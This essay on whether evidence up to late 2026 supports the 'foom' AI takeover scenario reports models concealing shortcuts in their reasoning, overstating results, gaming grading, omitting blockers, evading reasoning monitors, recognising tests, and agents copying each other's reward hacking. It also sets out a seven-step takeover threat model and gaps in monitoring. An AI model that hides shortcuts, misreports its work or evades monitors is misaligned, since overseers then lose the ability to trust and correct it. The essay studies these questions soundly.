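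Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was around 2054. In September 2026, an AI system seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such an event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

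Todd attributes his early mistakes partly to having to choose between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new one continued. Forecasters underestimated growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete in the same way. Extending the recent trend was again more accurate than people's judgment, but this time the trend was steep and the cautious forecasters were the ones who expected it to slow.

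He chose which forecasts to review, and most of them concern benchmarks and the revenue of AI companies. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most of them, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This is consistent with Hanson's view that automation spreads slowly, even though AI improved much faster than most people expected.

### The expert panel in 2026

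The institute now surveys a standing panel every month instead of waiting for another tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the panel, describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The panel's estimate of AI's future importance has risen modestly. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which is reasonable because they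 had been more mistaken. In the later survey, experts gave an 11% chance that AI would matter as much as the rise of humans.

Even these updated forecasts soon looked slow. The panel expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take people three to four hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

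Between 19 May and 10 June, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

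| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, which implies a chance of roughly 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. Forecasts of extinction would be lower, so comparing this 10% with the tournament's 3% for extinction does not show that experts tripled their estimate. The tournament's closest figure is the AI specialists' 12% for a catastrophe, but it came from different people and covered every rate of progress.

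The panel also made a forecast that events may soon test. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which puts the overall chance of one by then at roughly a third. Some members said that smaller disasters would push governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. The Forecasting Research Institute found that these members most often expected such disasters to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

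A month later the panel turned to AI's benefits, and it expected much slower growth than Hanson, who forecast an economy that doubles every few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which would double an economy in about 14 years. The experts gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more, which would double it in about seven years or less.

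The panel therefore expects much less growth than Hanson does from machines that can do nearly all human work, and much more danger. The two expectations are compatible, since a system could be dangerous without making the economy boom. But Hanson would probably ask how a machine that adds only three percentage points to growth could also be powerful enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and the medians don't provide an answer.

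### From accuracy to extinction

The tournament participants who predicted AI progress best had no distinctive view of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The participants who were best at predicting one another's answers did give lower estimates of every risk, but predicting answers well shows knowledge of other people's opinions, not of the future.

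Even for less distant questions, it is unclear how far forecasting skill extends. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks researchers need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question, including what would happen if some condition held. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe are conditional in this way, and they also concern an unprecedented event. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether people who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

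A forecaster's record on AI progress can still affect her estimate of the danger if she believes the danger depends on how fast AI progresses. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1%. They have since learned that AI is progressing faster than they expected, so by their own reasoning they should have raised their estimate some way towards 1%. But 1% is only a third of the AI specialists' estimate of 3%, so different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement.

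The panel's figures can be used in the same way. Suppose a forecaster accepts the experts' medians for 2100 and, to keep things simple, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her estimate of an AI catastrophe is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If she raises that chance from 20% to 60% because of the events of 2026, her estimate becomes 6.8%. Her record of underestimating AI is a good reason to make that change, but not a reason to believe the 10% or the 2%. Nobody has been able to score those two figures, which depend on what a very capable AI system would do and whether anyone could stop it.

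## What evidence now bears on each step of the AI scenario

When Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated foom in 2008, nobody had an AI system that could do research or work unsupervised. The only support for the seven takeover steps Hanson later listed was theory, or the fact that nobody could rule them out. By December 2026, researchers had seen small or partial versions of most of these steps, though mainly in tests.

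| Takeover step | Observed by December 2026 | Still theory or bare possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | AI speeds up parts of AI research | A system improves itself by many orders of magnitude |
| Failed monitoring | Gaps in one company's monitoring, and models that evade some monitors in tests | A system becomes extremely powerful before anyone stops it |
| Broad abilities | One model can work in many fields | One model outperforms people in nearly all of them |
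| Goals and plans | Agents carry out long tasks that people give them | An agent plans for years towards an aim nobody gave it |
| Loss of obedience | Models cheat and sometimes conceal it | A system permanently stops serving its owners |
| Changed values | Training produces behaviour nobody intended | Training produces a lasting wish for power over people |
| No opposition from other AIs | Agents copy each other's cheating | Rival AIs stand by while one of them takes over |

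Support for the claims in the last column varies. Yudkowsky and others have given detailed causal arguments for runaway self-improvement and for changed values. The claim that rival AIs would all stand by has much less support and comes closest to being a bare possibility.

### Hanson's present position

Hanson still thinks foom is very unlikely. In the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world below 1%, as he had in 2008. He explained his doubts again in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book.

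Hanson objects that the book's argument from the unpredictable results of training proves too much, because it also applies to our descendants. Selection and culture will change them, and we can't predict what they will want. By the same reasoning, he says, people should expect any powerful descendants to kill everyone weaker than themselves. Some readers told him that AI will change faster than people do. He answered that culture can also change human values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care how fast change happens in clock time.

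A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's design will almost certainly ruin it, but a competent engineer's changes may not. Our descendants may likewise keep what we value because people who value it will raise them, while an AI would keep it only if its developers managed to instill it. This is a good reply, but the dispute then depends again on how much control developers have over the results of training.

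Hanson also doubts the book's claim that people can influence AI only early on. He thinks there might be a long period in which people react to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like.

In September 2026, Hanson returned to an older complaint in a post called "Don't Other AIs". *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes an earlier version, in which he explains most disagreement about AI by saying that "some of us 'other' the AIs more", meaning that they treat AIs as outsiders to fear and control. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't show that their causal claims are wrong. Of the twelve posts he published on *Overcoming Bias* between 18 September and 26 October, only "Don't Other AIs" had AI in its title. Most of the others were about morality and cultural drift. He worries about values changing with nobody in control, but mainly in human societies.

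### Self-improvement

Two tests from October 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions about how close AI is to improving itself. One, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on eight unpublished AI research problems. It described the experiments it wanted, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported back, so programming skill made little difference. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding agent. Each model and expert had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, over at most five days.

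For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing each model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that.

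That could be how a runaway process begins. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing they took. On that measure, models improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be true if the last bit of improvement on a problem takes most of the computing. A model that ends up only slightly ahead of the expert can then pass the expert's score very early. The foom scenario requires systems to keep reaching higher levels, not just to reach a known level sooner.

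The models made progress without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. None of these, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, contained a major component missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Most of them combined known methods, and 8% of their submissions substantially changed a known method. So the result fits Hanson's view that most progress comes from many modest ideas, but it doesn't show that people are more inventive than models, at least within 40 hours of computing.

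The problems were also unusual in that each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores.

Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and TasteVal doesn't test this skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

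In the other October test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. It reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that, after running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

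Epoch AI's result and TasteVal's are compatible, since a model can be very good at raising a score and still poor at finding a new method. How much this speeds up AI research depends on how much of the work is of the first kind. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI makes half of the research work (s = 0.5) go 2.3 times as fast (k = 2.3), research as a whole goes about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did that half instantly, research would still only double in speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, so the overall speedup depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI can't do.

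Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into a model that the AI Futures Project uses to forecast AI. The probability of a runaway driven by better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at small, quickly scored problems grows at the same rate as skill at the much larger projects inside AI companies. Self-improvement by many orders of magnitude therefore remains theoretical, although some AI research has been observed to speed up.

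### Breadth and agency

Hanson's steps about broad abilities and about goals and plans looked much more speculative in 2008 than they do now that companies sell systems with both. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI has opened its personal agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. These agents can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked each time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

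These agents pursue goals that their users give them, and those goals usually end with the task. The foom scenario requires an agent that makes long plans for an aim its owners would reject. The wide use of agents shows that people will build and trust goal-directed machines, which some sceptics used to doubt. But it is only weak evidence that the machines will develop aims like that.

The agents are also less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. Epoch AI graded the models by hand against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level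 of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias would seriously hinder a system trying to improve itself, because it has to recognise which changes are improvements. Developers can partly avoid the problem by using automatic scores, so self-improvement may go much faster in areas where such scores exist.

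Unreliability would hinder a takeover as well as office work. An agent that completes each stage of a twenty-stage plan with 90% reliability will finish the whole plan only 12% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. But the evidence of unreliability comes from current models, and the foom scenario involves much stronger ones.

### Values, obedience and monitoring

An accident at Google supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces wants nobody intended. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

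The developers wanted an honest model but accidentally trained it to be less open. Google had a simple explanation, which was that the model had learned to avoid what the penalty punished, including talking about shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The accident is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training can go wrong, and for Hanson's view that people can predict and correct some of its effects. It would be more worrying if a model had developed a strange new aim with no visible connection to its training.

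Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon were mostly reassuring. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are also mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made these omissions much rarer. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, says the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

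Good test results are weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. A model with dangerous aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test and misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, it has a 90% chance of passing each one and about a 12% chance of passing twenty independent tests. If it recognises 98%, its chance of passing all twenty rises to about 82%, so a perfect record would be very little evidence against such a model. This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has dangerous aims, since a harmless model can recognise tests too.

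Neither company's results show a model trying to gain power for its own sake. The concealed shortcuts look more like an employee cutting corners and hoping the boss won't notice. Hanson expects roughly this, because he thinks people will control AI about as imperfectly as they control firms. But a more capable system that was equally dishonest could do far more damage.

In 2023 the LessWrong commenter RobertM argued that developers couldn't measure a model's dangerous qualities during training or stop in time. Developers now test for many dangerous abilities and use other AI systems to watch their agents. But METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found several gaps, and the company has since closed at least one of them. Monitoring is better than RobertM described, but not good enough to justify Hanson's confidence that ordinary testing would catch a system going wrong.

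### Whether other AIs would resist

Hanson expects that if one AI tried to take power, other AIs would notice and oppose it. He has good reason to doubt that AIs would naturally side with each other. Clever people could in principle unite against everyone else, but they have never seen themselves as one group, and AIs with different owners and tasks may have just as little in common.

However, AIs can fail together without a shared cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models, to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.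 In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents, but not much evidence about a takeover. An agent that copies a cheat saves itself work, and if the cheat was accepted, it may reasonably conclude that nobody minds. Helping a rival company's AI seize power would bring it no such obvious benefit. Vaid's agents were also teammates, whereas Hanson is thinking of AIs that work for competitors or the police.

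Vaid's results weaken the idea that having many AI watchers makes people safe. If ten watchers each have a 30% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one reports it is 97% if they decide independently, but only 30% if they all copy each other. Developers could reduce this danger by using different models and keeping the watchers from seeing what the others do.

### Whether one project could outgrow the world

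Several systems could misbehave without any of them becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. For foom, one project also has to get far ahead of its rivals, and so far the leading developers have stayed close together. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs on his blog that month. Google also has one of the strongest public models, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind.

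A lead of a few months could still become decisive if progress sped up. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If research efficiency doubles every three months, as TasteVal's multiplier has recently, the leader is twice as efficient as its rival. If it doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make the leader about 90 times as efficient. Today's close race is therefore evidence against a lone winner only if progress doesn't become much faster or the follower can copy what the leader learns.

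Computing power is spread among several companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned 2026 capital spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Amazon's share is about 30% of the four companies' total. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation in September, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use about 8 terawatt-hours, less than 2% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. Its share of AI computing is larger, because many data centres do other work, but still far below half.

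Computing power is less evenly distributed between countries. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. From that starting point, a Chinese project would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world unless it learned to use computing power far more efficiently. American companies have more computing power, but they also compete with each other.

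The finances of AI companies also support Hanson's view, though less clearly. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is still less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy. Quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144% to 47%, so nobody should expect revenue to keep growing twelvefold every year, which would take it past the size of today's world economy in about three years. Anthropic had also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so its suppliers will receive a large part of any gains. Hanson expects this kind of dependence on others to hold a single project back.

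### World growth and jobs

Hanson prefers to measure AI's progress by the growth of the world economy and the share of jobs that machines can do. Neither shows anything dramatic. The International Monetary Fund forecast in January 2026 that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year. At that rate it would double in about 21 years, whereas in the next growth mode Hanson describes, it would double every few months.

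The American job market has weakened but not collapsed. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reports unemployment of 4.0%. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about one for every 770 American jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

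Layoff counts could miss most of the effect if companies stop hiring. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributes the gap to hires that companies never made, and lists AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom might also explain part of it. None of these figures measures the share of work that machines do, which could rise while unemployment stays low because people move to other jobs.

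Charles Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains why powerful AI might leave growth unchanged for a long time. Jones compares the economy to a chain with *weak links*. Many tasks depend on each other, so slow human work on the remaining tasks will hold back the faster machines. The formula for research speed works the same way. Jones thinks these weak links could delay a large effect for decades, but that growth might rise from about 2% a year to more than 5% once AI has automated nearly all of them.

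Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion of growth within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). His view is compatible with Jones's, because the explosion depends on full automation and Jones explains why that may take so long. Jones has also gone to work for Anthropic, though the company first contacted him after he had finished the article.

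Hanson's indicators have moved about as slowly as he expected, but on Jones's account, they would have moved slowly even if very powerful AI were only a few years away.

### Which findings separate the two sides

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps explain why new facts often don't settle this dispute. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, but the speakers disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast's guests may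 not be typical, but Hanson and Shapira have a similar disagreement.

A finding can favor one person's view over another's only if the two would have predicted different results. The table shows what Hanson and Shapira would probably have predicted, based on their arguments.

| Finding | Hanson's likely prediction | Shapira's likely prediction | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's research ability improves very quickly | Slower progress | Fast progress | Shapira |
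| Several developers stay close together | Yes | Perhaps, until AI passes a threshold | Hanson, slightly |
| Growth and employment change little | Yes | Yes, until very late | Neither |
| Models cheat and conceal it | Yes, much as employees do | Yes, as a sign of unintended goals | Neither |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Less spreading, because AIs check each other | Some spreading | Shapira, slightly |

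The speed of AI's progress is the clearest difference. In the 2024 debate, Hanson thought it quite plausible that people would still do some jobs better than machines in 2100, partly because he extrapolated the slow trend in automation. Shapira argued that AI was rapidly improving at more kinds of task, and events since have supported his view. But fast progress is compatible with Hanson's view that many competing projects will share the gains.

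Evidence about a lone winner favours Hanson, although less strongly. If foom depended on one small team finding a secret insight, developers would probably have had less need for enormous data centres over the past few years, and the gaps between them would probably have been larger. Shapira can reply that AI hasn't reached his threshold yet. That reply becomes less convincing as AI gets closer to automating its own research while several companies are still level.

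Even good evidence for individual steps doesn't make the whole sequence likely. Suppose a forecaster had given each of Hanson's seven steps an independent 50% chance, for a combined probability of 0.8%. If she now considers two of the steps, broad abilities and goal-directed action, certain, the combined probability rises to 3.1%. To stay below 1%, she would have to give the other five steps less than a 40% chance each on average. Hanson may have reasons to do that, but anyone who reached a very low probability partly by doubting that AI would be broad or have goals should now raise it.

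She can't fill in the remaining steps with experimental results. Vaid's 94% is the share of agents that copied a cheat on a task, so she shouldn't use it as the probability that rival AIs would tolerate a takeover. The observations also come from different systems. Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently, a Google model concealed shortcuts, and Vaid's agents copied their teammates. The foom scenario requires a single system to improve enormously, acquire aims its owners would reject, hide them and defeat everyone who resists. Nobody has seen one system do all of this, even on a small scale.
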